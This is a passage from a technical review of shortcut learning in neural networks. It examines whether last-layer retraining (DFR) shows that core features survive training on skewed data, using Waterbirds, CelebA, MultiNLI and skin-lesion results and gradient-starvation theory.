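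The 77.3% accuracy at perfect correlation is far above the 20% expected by chance with five classes, so a new last layer can still recover much of the digit's shape. This doesn't show that the network learned the shape in order to classify digits. As with the coats, some of the accuracy could come from features that the network uses for the shortcut.

Correlation strength also affects what happens to the shortcut. In the *Complexity Matters* (2024) experiments, the network still encoded a strongly correlated shortcut after long training, but a shortcut with a correlation of around 0.6 faded as the network learned the core feature.

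### Perfect correlation with a pretrained network

Pretraining explains most of the apparent contradiction between the Waterbirds and MNIST-CIFAR results. The Waterbirds network trained without minority groups reached 89.9% worst-group accuracy with a new last layer, even though the background had predicted the label perfectly during training. But when Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to a network trained only on ImageNet, it already reached 88.7%. This baseline serves the same purpose as the digit-only control, and it means that little of the accuracy can be attributed to training on Waterbirds. The comparison is approximate, because they fitted the two last layers on different data. Still, the experiment mainly shows that training on perfectly correlated data did not destroy a feature the network already had.

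A network trained from random weights did much worse on the standard Waterbirds data, even though the data include minority examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 6.9% before DFR and 53.9% after it. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which at 4,795 images is too small for learning good features from scratch.

On CelebA, where gender did not predict hair color perfectly even without the blond men, fine-tuning mattered more. Without fine-tuning, the ImageNet network reached only 73.1% after DFR, while a network trained on CelebA from random weights reached 85.0%.

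Shah and colleagues also tested whether a network that already uses complex features keeps using them once an easy feature is available. They mixed the network's weights with random ones and trained it on data containing both kinds of feature. If at least half of the mixture was random, the network ended up relying only on the easy feature. With less randomness, it kept using the complex features, but considerably less than before. Even without any random weights, it came to rely partly on the easy feature.

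### The boundary between the two conditions

In most of these experiments, the core feature survives when the training data contain enough examples on which the shortcut fails. The network still neglects the feature, but training a new last layer can correct most of this. When the shortcut never fails, the outcome depends on whether something else helps the network learn the core feature. The core feature may be nearly as easy to learn as the shortcut, as with the 7s and 9s, or share features with it, as with the coats and dresses, or come from pretraining, as with the birds. A network without any of these advantages, such as a ResNet-20 learning cars and trucks from scratch, largely fails to represent the core feature.

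This boundary reconciles much of the evidence from 2020 with that from 2022. Shah and colleagues trained their image classifiers on data in which a digit predicted the label perfectly, and Hermann and Lampinen observed some of the suppression when color and shape predicted the label equally well. Most of the successful retraining in 2022 used data with minority examples, and usually pretrained networks too.

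It does not account for the XOR experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, in which the easy feature suppressed the harder one even though the easy feature was wrong on a fifth of the examples. The digit was wrong far less often in all of the Dominoes datasets. The small training set may be partly responsible for the suppression, and so may the errors in XOR itself, which was wrong on a tenth of the examples.

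Neither explanation applies to another experiment by Shah and colleagues. They trained fully connected networks on 40,000 examples with one easy feature, which allowed at most 95% accuracy, and 49 complex features that each predicted the label perfectly. Each complex feature was a number whose range they divided into seven bands, alternating between the classes. Without the easy feature, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% test accuracy. With it, they reached about 95%, and accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers randomized the easy feature. Trying 180 combinations of training settings for each network did not prevent this.

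This test measured only the networks' outputs, so it does not show whether the complex features were suppressed or neglected. The easy feature failed about as often as the background does in Waterbirds. The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the easy feature alone allows, so they had memorized most of the examples where it fails. These exceptions therefore help a harder feature survive only if the network learns that feature before it memorizes them.

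## What successful retraining does and does not prove

A network trained on Waterbirds misclassifies many waterbirds on land, and a new last layer corrects most of those errors. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies "in the weights assigned to these features" and not in the features themselves. Their argument has five steps:

1. Retraining only the last layer greatly improves accuracy on minority groups.
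2. A last layer can only reweight what the frozen extractor gives it.
3. The core feature was therefore already in the representation.
4. Ordinary training on the skewed data had therefore taught the network that feature.
5. The original last layer was therefore responsible for the errors.

Some of these conclusions can be true while others are false. For example, a feature can be present without having come from the training data, and accuracy on a minority group can rise even if the classifier relies on the shortcut as much as before.

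### What a new last layer can add

A last layer cannot compute a feature such as XOR, but it can add up many weak signals, even if the original network never combined them that way. Successful retraining therefore shows that the core feature is linearly decodable, but not that the network already had a distinct "waterbird" feature that only needed a larger weight.

The new layer also learns from new images, and those images alone might be enough to learn the task. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by retraining progressively more of the network from scratch on the balanced validation images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer and 35.6% when they retrained every layer. A few hundred balanced images are too few for a network to learn about birds from scratch, so the frozen extractor must have supplied most of what the new layer used. On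 CelebA, the two figures were 88.3% and 77.8%. Hair color is evidently easy to learn from a few hundred photographs, so a CelebA score in the seventies is weak evidence about the extractor.

How much accuracy retraining restores also depends on the method. Kirichenko and colleagues compared several ways of adjusting the last layer of an ERM network:

| What they fitted | Images | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
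|---|---|---|---|
| One scaling factor per class | Training set, classes balanced | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| New last layer | Training set, classes balanced | 74.5% | 52.9% |
| New last layer | Training set, groups drawn equally often | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| New last layer | Validation set, groups drawn equally often | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| DFR | Training set, groups cut to equal size | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| DFR | Validation set, groups cut to equal size | 92.9% | 88.3% |

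Drawing equally from each group repeats the few minority images many times, whereas DFR discards majority images. DFR's penalty and averaging may also explain part of the difference. A researcher who tried only the first three methods on CelebA might have concluded that training suppressed hair color. A high score is good evidence that a feature is decodable, but a low score may only reflect a poorly fitted last layer.

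### Where the core feature came from

Most of these networks were pretrained on other data before training on the benchmark. To find out which stage supplied the core feature, a researcher can skip either stage and fit a new last layer to the resulting network. The table gives worst-group accuracy after DFR. The figures for the two image datasets come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and those for MultiNLI come from Izmailov and colleagues.

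| Dataset | Pretraining only | Benchmark training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (ResNet-50) | 88.7% | 53.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (ResNet-50) | 73.1% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (BERT) | 37.4% | 45.4% | 73.8% |

On Waterbirds, as noted earlier, most of the accuracy comes from ImageNet features. Izmailov and colleagues got a similar result, 88.2%, for the ImageNet network without fine-tuning on Waterbirds. They also tried ConvNext Large, a more recent image network. It was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection whose classes include many of the birds in Waterbirds. After DFR, its accuracy was 94.0% without fine-tuning on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features.

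Kirichenko and colleagues anticipate the objection that DFR is simply transfer learning, the reuse of features from one task for another. They reply that ImageNet features alone do not work nearly as well. That is true on CelebA, where the gap is 15 points, but on Waterbirds the gap is only four. In another of their experiments, an ImageNet network fine-tuned on the balanced validation images, without the training set, reached 89.3% on Waterbirds.

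Training on CelebA taught the core feature, since the network trained only on CelebA scored well above the one trained only on ImageNet. This contribution shrinks with stronger pretraining. The largest ConvNext scored 88.3% on CelebA without any training on it, while the best score Izmailov and colleagues reached after training was 92.2%. They also fitted classifiers to predict the shortcut, gender, from the same representations. For many of the networks, training on CelebA made gender less decodable, so it weakened the shortcut in the representation while strengthening the core feature.

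On MultiNLI, neither pretraining nor training on the dataset is enough by itself. A new last layer on pretrained BERT does little better than guessing among three answers, and BERT trained on MultiNLI from random weights reaches only 45.4%. Pretrained BERT may already have contained the necessary information in a nonlinear form, but training on MultiNLI made it much easier for a linear classifier to use. Training had this effect on all four language models that Izmailov and colleagues tested. DeBERTa-Large, a stronger model, went from 61.8% to 84.8%.

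The choice of network and pretraining generally affected the representation more than the training method did. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the FMOW satellite images and a set of chest X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly across networks with average accuracy before it. Replacing ResNet-50 with a ConvNext pretrained on more data raised worst-group accuracy after DFR from 91.1% to 97.2% on Waterbirds and from 41.6% to 50.6% on FMOW. Replacing ERM with group DRO or another robustness method raised this accuracy by at most one or two points on any dataset.

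### A "free lunch" from skewed data

DFR differs from ERM in both the part of the network it trains and the data it uses, so either could explain the improvement. An experiment by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, seemed to show that the data did not need to be better balanced. They split a skewed training set at random, trained a network on one part, and then fitted a new last layer to the other, drawing each class equally often but ignoring the groups. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over a network trained on the whole set with balanced classes. They called the improvement a "free lunch" because it needed no new images or labels, and said it was unexplained because both parts of the data were equally skewed.

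In the main comparison, the new last layer learned from half of each dataset's validation set. The ERM network also trained on those images, so the retrained network had no extra data.

| Dataset | ERM, classes balanced | New last layer, classes balanced | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 67.2% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.4% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

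If refitting on equally skewed data helps, then something other than the skew is wrong with how ERM fits the last layer. Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte and Muthukumar, looked for such a fault.

### Neural collapse and the maximum margin

Their initial hypothesis combined neural collapse, described earlier, with a known tendency of gradient descent. They measured how far the representations in each class had shrunk toward the class average as

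NC₁ = (1/K) · tr(Σ_within · Σ_between⁺),

where K is the number of classes, Σ_within is the covariance of the representations around their class averages, Σ_between is the covariance of those averages, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. If the representation had a single entry, this would be the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, divided again by K. It approaches zero as the images in each class become indistinguishable.

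A last layer fitted to training images whose features have collapsed would mostly learn to separate typical majority images. Held-out images would give a new last layer more varied examples. Gradient descent on an unregularized logistic loss also moves gradually toward the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under certain conditions, theory links that classifier to the best possible worst-group accuracy.

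The experiments supported neither part of the hypothesis. NC₁ fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant, within a factor of ten of its value on held-out images. The new last layers were still some way from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual amount of training. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. The results on Waterbirds and CelebA were similar when Hill and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a Swin Transformer.

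NC₁ averages over the whole training set, so a change that affected only the minority images would barely alter it. Networks seem to represent minority images they trained on differently from new ones, so held-out images can have an advantage even without neural collapse.

### Why the free lunch was not free

Hill and colleagues found that a new last layer clearly beat ERM only when the data used to train that layer were better balanced between groups. They also gave the ERM network the held-out images, so neither method had more data. They varied class balancing separately in the two stages. When neither stage balanced the classes, the new last layer was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets.

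This explains most of the results that LaBonte and colleagues reported. On Waterbirds, their held-out images came from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears about equally often on both backgrounds. Sampling the two classes equally therefore meant sampling all four groups about equally, so the method was effectively DFR. As expected, the two scores were nearly the same, at 92.6% and 92.4%. Hill and colleagues avoided this by taking the held-out images from the training set.

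On CelebA and CivilComments, the held-out data were as skewed as the training data, but the ERM baseline was unusually weak. LaBonte and colleagues trained it on balanced classes by drawing examples from the smaller class more often, which can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy on these two datasets during long training. Much of the improvement from retraining came from undoing this damage.

Balancing the classes also changes the balance of the groups. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images, but 2.9% of a sample with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. Blond women still outnumber blond men by 16 to 1 in that sample, which fits with DFR's much higher score on CelebA. MultiNLI is a useful check because its three classes are already the same size, so class balancing cannot improve the balance of the groups. On MultiNLI, the retrained last layer scored 4.5 points below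 ERM in experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, and ERM beat every version of class-balanced retraining in experiments by Hill and colleagues.

LaBonte and colleagues also found evidence that balance matters. Averaged over the four datasets, a new last layer reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy with class balancing and 76% without it. They also came close to DFR without group labels by fine-tuning the last layer on held-out images that the network and an earlier version of it classified differently, because such images include a larger share of the worst group. This method reached 83.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, about ten points more than class balancing.

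Three exceptions remain among the 64 combinations of dataset and balancing methods that Hill and colleagues tried. In these, the new last layer beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. The researchers suggest that the particular examples used for retraining may matter here. With only three runs per combination, some of the exceptions could also be due to chance.

These results show that the last layer's error arose from the imbalance between groups in the training data, although retraining the layer can correct it. The original weights suited that data, and a new layer fitted to equally skewed data would do no better. One finding on CelebA locates the damage in the last layer more directly. Increasing the smaller class's weight in the loss made ERM perform very poorly, but class-balanced retraining of the last layer on the same extractor matched the best ERM network to within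 one standard deviation, so the poor training procedure had left the extractor largely intact.

### Skin lesions and colored patches

High worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee that a new last layer has stopped using the shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines this with a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign images show a colored patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing.

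| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on malignant lesions without a patch, ERM's worst group, but fell by 16.6 points on benign lesions without a patch, which became the new worst group. The average over the two classes for images without patches therefore rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Most of the apparent gain could come from the model predicting "malignant" more often, which requires changing only the constant that the last layer adds to its score. Such a change would be expected, since 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of the validation images.

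The ERM network was also about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch. If it had treated the pasted patches as strong evidence for "benign", its accuracy should have been lower on the malignant lesions that had them. After DFR, accuracy in both classes was higher on images with patches than on images without them. This may be because the new last layer learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since every patch in a malignant image had been pasted in.

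In the same researchers' Waterbirds experiment, retraining raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6% and on landbirds on water from 86.5% to 91.3%. A change in the constant cannot explain both gains, because making the network more likely to answer "waterbird" would have helped the first group and hurt the second. The new last layer must have reduced the influence of the background.

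### Neurons that mix the two features

Le and colleagues then looked at which neurons (entries of the representation) DFR had kept. It had set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero for the skin images and 65% for Waterbirds. They used *class activation maps* to find out what individual neurons responded to. The last convolutional part of a ResNet-50 computes each neuron's activations at 49 positions in a standard-sized image, and the representation contains their average. A map of the 49 values shows where in the image the neuron is active. Adding up all the neurons' maps, each multiplied by that neuron's last-layer weight, shows which regions contribute to the class score.

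Some of the neurons that DFR discarded responded to patches or to the edges of the image. Among the neurons with large weights, some responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but mainly to the patch when there was one. In some images, the combined map for the retrained network was still active over the patch, but less than over the lesion. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR did not remove every spurious correlation.

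A mixed neuron does not prove this by itself, because the last layer may be able to cancel the patch's contribution. Suppose one neuron computes z_c + z_s and another computes z_s, where z_c stands for the lesion and z_s for the patch. Weights of 1 and −1 give

(z_c + z_s) − z_s = z_c,

and the patch no longer affects the score, although both neurons respond to it. No such cancellation is possible if a neuron stops responding to the lesion whenever a patch is present. In that case the neuron contains no information about the lesion in those images, and the last layer has to get it from other neurons. The published maps look more like this second kind of mixing.

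Activation maps are weak evidence for deciding between these possibilities. They are coarse, and they show where a neuron is active but not what it responds to there. Each position also receives information from a large part of the picture, so activity over the lesion may partly reflect a patch next to it. Le and colleagues present only a few example images and neurons, and they don't count the mixed neurons or measure how much they affect the answers. They acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not apply to other datasets.

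A stronger test would remove the patch from an image and record how the score changes. Chew and Wang ran a similar test, described earlier, on a different dataset. Their result makes it plausible that networks often still rely partly on the shortcut after retraining.

### The conclusions that survive

| Dataset | Was the core feature decodable? | Did the benchmark's training data teach it? | Was the last layer responsible for the extra errors? |
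|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes | Only a little; most of it came from ImageNet | Yes, for most of them |
| CelebA | Yes | Yes, and pretraining helped | Yes, for most of them |
| CivilComments | Yes | Not tested | Yes, for most of them |
| MultiNLI | Partly | Yes, but only with pretraining | Only to a small extent |
| Skin lesions | Partly | Not tested | Possibly, but mainly through its constant |

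The best-supported claim is that the representation already contained the core feature. There is also good evidence from CelebA, and from MultiNLI for pretrained models, that the network learned this feature through ordinary training on skewed data. Waterbirds provides little evidence for this second claim, although it is the dataset researchers most often use to illustrate it.

On MultiNLI, the extractor matters more than the last layer. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 73.8%, but replacing BERT with DeBERTa-Large raised it to 81.2% without retraining the last layer. When LaBonte and colleagues included the held-out examples in ERM's training data, DFR's advantage on this dataset was only 1.6 points.

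## Why gradient training suppresses some features and merely underweights others

Gradient training changes a network's weights only in response to its errors. A shortcut removes most of the errors early, so the network can learn the harder feature only from those that remain. If enough error remains for long enough, the network learns the harder feature but neglects it, relying more on the shortcut. The harder feature never develops if too little error remains too soon, and it is then suppressed relative to a network trained without the shortcut.

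Several groups have derived such outcomes for small, simplified networks. Some of their theorems seem to contradict each other, mainly because they rest on different assumptions.

### Gradient starvation

Suppose a network gives each image a score f, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and the label y is +1 or −1. The *margin* m = y · f is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is then ln(1 + e^(−m)) for each example. The size of its slope determines how strongly the example pushes on the weights:

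error signal = 1 / (1 + e^m).

The signal is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut gives an image a margin of 5, that image contributes about 1/75 as much to learning the bird as it did at the start.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for a related effect, in which a feature found in every example of a class slows the learning of one found in only some of them. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, applied the idea to features of different strengths. They trained a two-layer network to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network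 used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard forms of regularization did not restore the curved boundary.

Gradient starvation also provably occurs in a very wide network with two interacting features, where making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof uses an approximation in which training barely changes the network's internal features, so it explains how a feature loses influence on the output. This is closer to neglect than to suppression.

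To counteract starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, a method they call spectral decoupling. The loss for each example becomes

ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (μ/2) · m²,

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. This loss is lowest at the same moderate margin for every example. A network that relies on the shortcut gives majority examples a much higher margin than minority examples, so it cannot reach this minimum on both.

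The researchers tested spectral decoupling on colored digits. Color agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels did not match the digit, so the best possible accuracy from shape alone was 75%. On the test images, a network trained with standard empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored 23.7%, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. When the images contained only color, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the shortcut, but the one trained with spectral decoupling had also learned to use shape. The researchers had access to the test conditions when they chose the method's settings, so the result shows that the penalty can change which features a network uses but doesn't show that it would do so without that access.

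On CelebA, the same approach raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. DFR reached 88.3% with a feature extractor trained with ordinary ERM, so starvation on that dataset probably limits how much the network uses hair color more than how well it represents that feature.

### How much error the shortcut leaves

Qiu, Kuang and Goel, in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how much the shortcut slows the learning of the core feature. Let λ be the correlation strength, and suppose the network has learned only the shortcut. Its score is +γ or −γ, so its margin is γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples. The average loss is

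λ · ln(1 + e^(−γ)) + (1 − λ) · ln(1 + e^γ).

Its slope with respect to γ is 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) − λ, which is zero at

γ = ln(λ / (1 − λ)).

This is the log-odds that the shortcut is right. At this point, each majority example has an error signal of 1 − λ and each minority example one of λ. Multiplying each signal by its group's share of the data gives λ(1 − λ) for both groups.

The two groups push the shortcut's weight in opposite directions, so it stops changing. The core feature agrees with the label in both groups, so their pushes add up to 2λ(1 − λ). If the shortcut were uninformative, γ would be 0, every example would have a signal of 1/2, and so would the total. The shortcut therefore multiplies the core feature's gradient by

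2λ(1 − λ) / (1/2) = 4λ(1 − λ).

| Correlation strength λ | Shortcut margin γ | Core gradient, relative to an uninformative shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 |
| 1 | No finite value | 0 |

The minority examples supply half of the remaining signal, however rare they are. At a correlation of 95%, each one contributes 19 times as much as a majority example, which helps explain why a few exceptions can matter so much.

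It also suggests that if the network memorizes the exceptions, their half of the signal disappears and nothing holds the shortcut's margin at γ. As that margin grows, the majority's half fades too. This could explain why the fully connected networks of Shah and colleagues relied on an easy feature that was wrong 5% of the time, despite having fitted most of the exceptions.

The calculation assumes unlimited data, a fully learned shortcut and a core feature that does not yet affect the score. It therefore describes the start of learning the core feature.

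Qiu and colleagues also trained small networks on strings of bits. Both features were parities, which depend on whether the number of −1s among certain bits is even or odd, and the shortcut used fewer bits than the core feature. When the networks received new examples at every step, the time to learn the core feature hardly changed until λ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. The factor 4λ(1 − λ) likewise changes little near 0.5, then falls rapidly near 1. The researchers suggest two further causes: only a strong enough correlation gives the shortcut a larger initial gradient than the core feature, and networks have more trouble unlearning strongly correlated shortcuts.

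The networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99. With a fixed training set of 20,000 examples instead, many runs ended with the core feature poorly learned. The same slowdown can therefore merely delay learning of the core feature or lead to its suppression, depending on whether the network learns it before the useful error runs out.

Simpler shortcuts interfered more with learning the core feature because the networks learned them sooner, which reduced the core feature's gradient earlier. For parities, the initial gradient shrinks by roughly a factor of the input length for every two bits added to the feature. Imperfect correlation reduces the shortcut's initial gradient much less. At λ = 0.9, it multiplies that gradient by 2λ − 1, or 0.8. Even shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature slowed its learning.

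### The limit of perfect correlation

At λ = 1, no exceptions stop the shortcut's margin from growing. The error signal keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Suppose the shortcut's margin is a single weight that starts at zero and changes at a rate equal to the error signal. It then satisfies

γ + e^γ − 1 = t,

where t is the training time. After 10,000 units of time, γ is about 9.2. The core feature always agrees with the shortcut, so the total signal available to it over that period is also 9.2. With λ = 0.99, the total would be roughly 200, and with an uninformative shortcut it would be 5,000, if the core feature did not itself reduce the error in the meantime.

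The calculation leaves out almost everything about a real network, but it fits the sharp difference between 99% and 100% correlation in the Dominoes experiments. It also allows a core feature that needs little training to develop even when the correlation is perfect, as the distinction between 7 and 9 did.

### Separate neurons for the two features

The gradient calculation treats the score as the sum of a shortcut part and a core part. Qiu and colleagues found such a division in their networks trained on bit strings. Almost all the neurons that learned the shortcut kept responding to it throughout training. Other neurons, which had not responded strongly to the shortcut at the beginning, learned the core feature later.

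Under certain conditions, a neuron devoted to the shortcut provably receives no gradient toward the core feature. In a small network, such neurons may take up capacity that the core feature needs. The core feature would then be suppressed in a way that a new last layer could not repair.

They looked for the same division in image networks by fitting one new last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the shortcut. They then counted the neurons with large weights in each.

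| Dataset | Neurons used for core feature | Neurons used for shortcut | Used for both | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 10 |

The last column gives the overlap expected between two random selections of the same sizes from the 2,048 neurons that feed a ResNet-50's last layer. The actual overlap is small, but no smaller than expected by chance. The counts therefore show that classifiers can detect the two features using mostly different neurons, but not that training separates the features. A neuron can also respond to both features but get a large weight in only one of the classifiers, so these results do not conflict with the mixed neurons that Le and colleagues found in the skin-lesion network.

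The weights in the bit-string networks give clearer evidence of what a new last layer changes. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight was originally 1.53 for core neurons and 0.97 for shortcut neurons. Retraining on equally skewed data lowered these averages to 0.57 and 0.16, while retraining on balanced data instead lowered them to 0.57 and 0.01. Balancing the data therefore brought the average shortcut weight close to zero but didn't change the average core weight.

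### Neglect as the choice with the lowest loss

A network that has learned the core feature perfectly well can still reduce its average loss by relying on the shortcut. Suppose the core part of the score adds a margin c to every example. The shortcut adds s to the margin of majority examples and subtracts s from that of minority examples. Qiu and colleagues write the average loss as

L = λ · ln(1 + e^(−(c + s))) + (1 − λ) · ln(1 + e^(−(c − s))).

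For a fixed core margin c, the best shortcut margin is the value of s at which the two groups push equally hard:

λ / (1 + e^(c + s)) = (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(c − s)).

With u = e^s, this becomes a quadratic equation,

(1 − λ) · e^c · u² − (2λ − 1) · u − λ · e^c = 0,

with one positive solution,

u = [2λ − 1 + √((2λ − 1)² + 4λ(1 − λ) · e^(2c))] / [2(1 − λ) · e^c].

For λ = 0.95 and c = 1,

u = (0.9 + √(0.81 + 1.404)) / 0.2718 = 8.78,

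so s = ln 8.78 = 2.17. The margin of minority examples is 1 − 2.17 = −1.17, and the network misclassifies them. For c = 2,

u = (0.9 + √(0.81 + 10.374)) / 0.7389 = 5.74,

so s = 1.75. Minority examples then have a margin of 0.25, and the network classifies them correctly.

| Core margin c | Best shortcut margin s at λ = 0.95 | Margin on minority examples | Core gradient, relative to balanced data |
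|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | −2.94 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.17 | −1.17 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Very large | 1.47 | Very large | 0.44 |

In every row except the first, the core part of the score has the right sign for every image, so a probe could decode the core feature without error. But at c = 1, the network misclassifies every minority example. The training loss is still lower this way, because slightly higher confidence on 95% of the examples reduces the loss more than the errors on the other 5% increase it.

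The minority margin changes sign at

c = ½ · ln((3λ − 1) / (1 − λ)),

which is 1.81 for λ = 0.95 and 2.64 for λ = 0.99. A stronger correlation therefore requires a larger core margin before the network gets the exceptions right.

On balanced data, λ is 0.5 and the quadratic reduces to u² = 1, so the best shortcut margin is zero whatever the core margin. This fits the finding by Hill and colleagues that a new last layer helps only if it is trained on better-balanced data, since equally skewed data would lead to the same shortcut margin as before.

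The example holds c fixed, but training would also increase c if c were free to vary, since a larger core margin reduces the loss on every example. In practice, c stays limited because training ends, a penalty keeps the weights small, or the core signal is noisy. In the equation from Qiu and colleagues, s approaches half the log-odds, ½ · ln(λ / (1 − λ)), or 1.47 at λ = 0.95, as c grows without limit, although they state that it approaches zero. The shortcut therefore keeps some weight even in a network that has learned the core feature very well.

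### Three theorems about the core feature

Three papers from 2023 reach different conclusions about whether ERM learns the core feature. Chen, Huang and colleagues proved in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that ERM learns both the core feature and the shortcut, but learns the shortcut faster. Ye, Zou and Zhang proved in *Freeze then Train* that ERM learns the core feature well enough for last-layer retraining only if that feature is less noisy than the shortcut. Deng, Yang and colleagues proved in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* that ERM hardly learns the core feature.

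| Theorem | Network | Core feature's disadvantage | Period covered | Does ERM learn the core feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | Two layers, linear | Agrees with the label less often | Whole training run | Yes, but more slowly than the shortcut |
| Ye and colleagues | Two layers, linear | Noise, if greater than the shortcut's | Until training converges | Well, if its noise is much lower than the shortcut's |
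| Deng and colleagues | Two layers, cubic | Weaker signal in the input | Early phase only | Almost not at all |

#### Two imperfect features

In the data that Chen, Huang and colleagues analyzed, both features appear in the input with equal strength, and each sometimes doesn't match the label. In their main example, the core feature is wrong 25% of the time, and the shortcut is wrong 10% of the time in one part of the data and 20% in the other. If the parts are equally large, the shortcut's overall error rate is 15%.

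Because the two features make independent errors, each provides information that the other lacks. The best classifier weights each feature by its log-odds of being correct, which are ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 for the core feature and ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73 for the shortcut. It follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree, but still gives the core feature considerable weight.

Both features are easy for the linear network to extract. At the start of training, the gradient for each is proportional to its average agreement with the label, counting errors as −1. That average is 0.5 for the core feature and 0.7 for the shortcut, so the shortcut grows only 1.4 times as fast. The theorem explains neglect well, but it does not account for differences in how hard the features are to extract.

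#### Noise in the core feature

Ye and colleagues also studied a linear network, but theirs predicts a number instead of a class. The label equals the core signal plus noise with standard deviation η_core. In training, the shortcut equals the label plus noise with standard deviation η_spu. In the test data, the shortcut is only that noise.

The predictor with the lowest training loss gives the core feature the share

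α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the weight, and the shortcut the rest. If η_core is 0.1 and η_spu is 0.3, the core feature's share is 90%. If the two values are reversed, it is 10%.

These shares affect last-layer retraining because the representation can mix the two features. If the representation has a single entry containing the features in these proportions, the new last layer can amplify the core signal only by amplifying the shortcut's noise too. With a core share of 90%, the layer has to multiply the entry by 1/0.9 to restore the core signal to full strength, and the noise then has a standard deviation of (0.1 × 0.3) / 0.9, or about 0.03. With a core share of 10%, the layer has to multiply the entry by 10, and the noise's standard deviation becomes (0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1, or 0.9.

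For larger networks, Ye and colleagues proved that if the core noise is smaller than the shortcut noise, the test error after retraining approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the best possible error. In the first example, this factor is 1.11. When the core noise is larger, they proved that the error has a lower bound, which can rise well above the best possible error as η_core/η_spu grows.

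Suppression was tested on real images by fitting new last layers to pretrained networks before and after ERM training, with the pretrained network as the baseline. In a version of Dominoes, the noise in the object labels (core noise) and in the digits (shortcut noise) varied from 0 to 20%. ERM training raised probe accuracy by 6.7 points when the core noise was lower than the shortcut noise, and reduced it by 12 points in the least favorable setting.

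On Waterbirds, where the background is wrong 5% of the time, training raised worst-group accuracy after retraining by 1.8 points when the labels were clean. Training became harmful with 6% of the labels changed, and lowered accuracy by 5.5 points with 10% changed. On CelebA, with 6% shortcut noise, training still helped slightly at 10% core noise, although in theory the switch from helping to hurting should come when the two noise levels are equal.

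Wrong labels can also damage a representation even without a shortcut, because the network has to memorize them. But in the Dominoes experiment, a more reliable digit reduced the benefit of training even when the number of wrong object labels was held constant. Competition from the shortcut therefore accounts for at least some of the loss.

The theorem does not explain Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment, where the network failed to represent the core feature even though that feature was less noisy than the easy one. In a linear model, both features are equally easy to compute, so the model does not capture the difficulty of computing XOR.

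#### A race that the stronger feature wins

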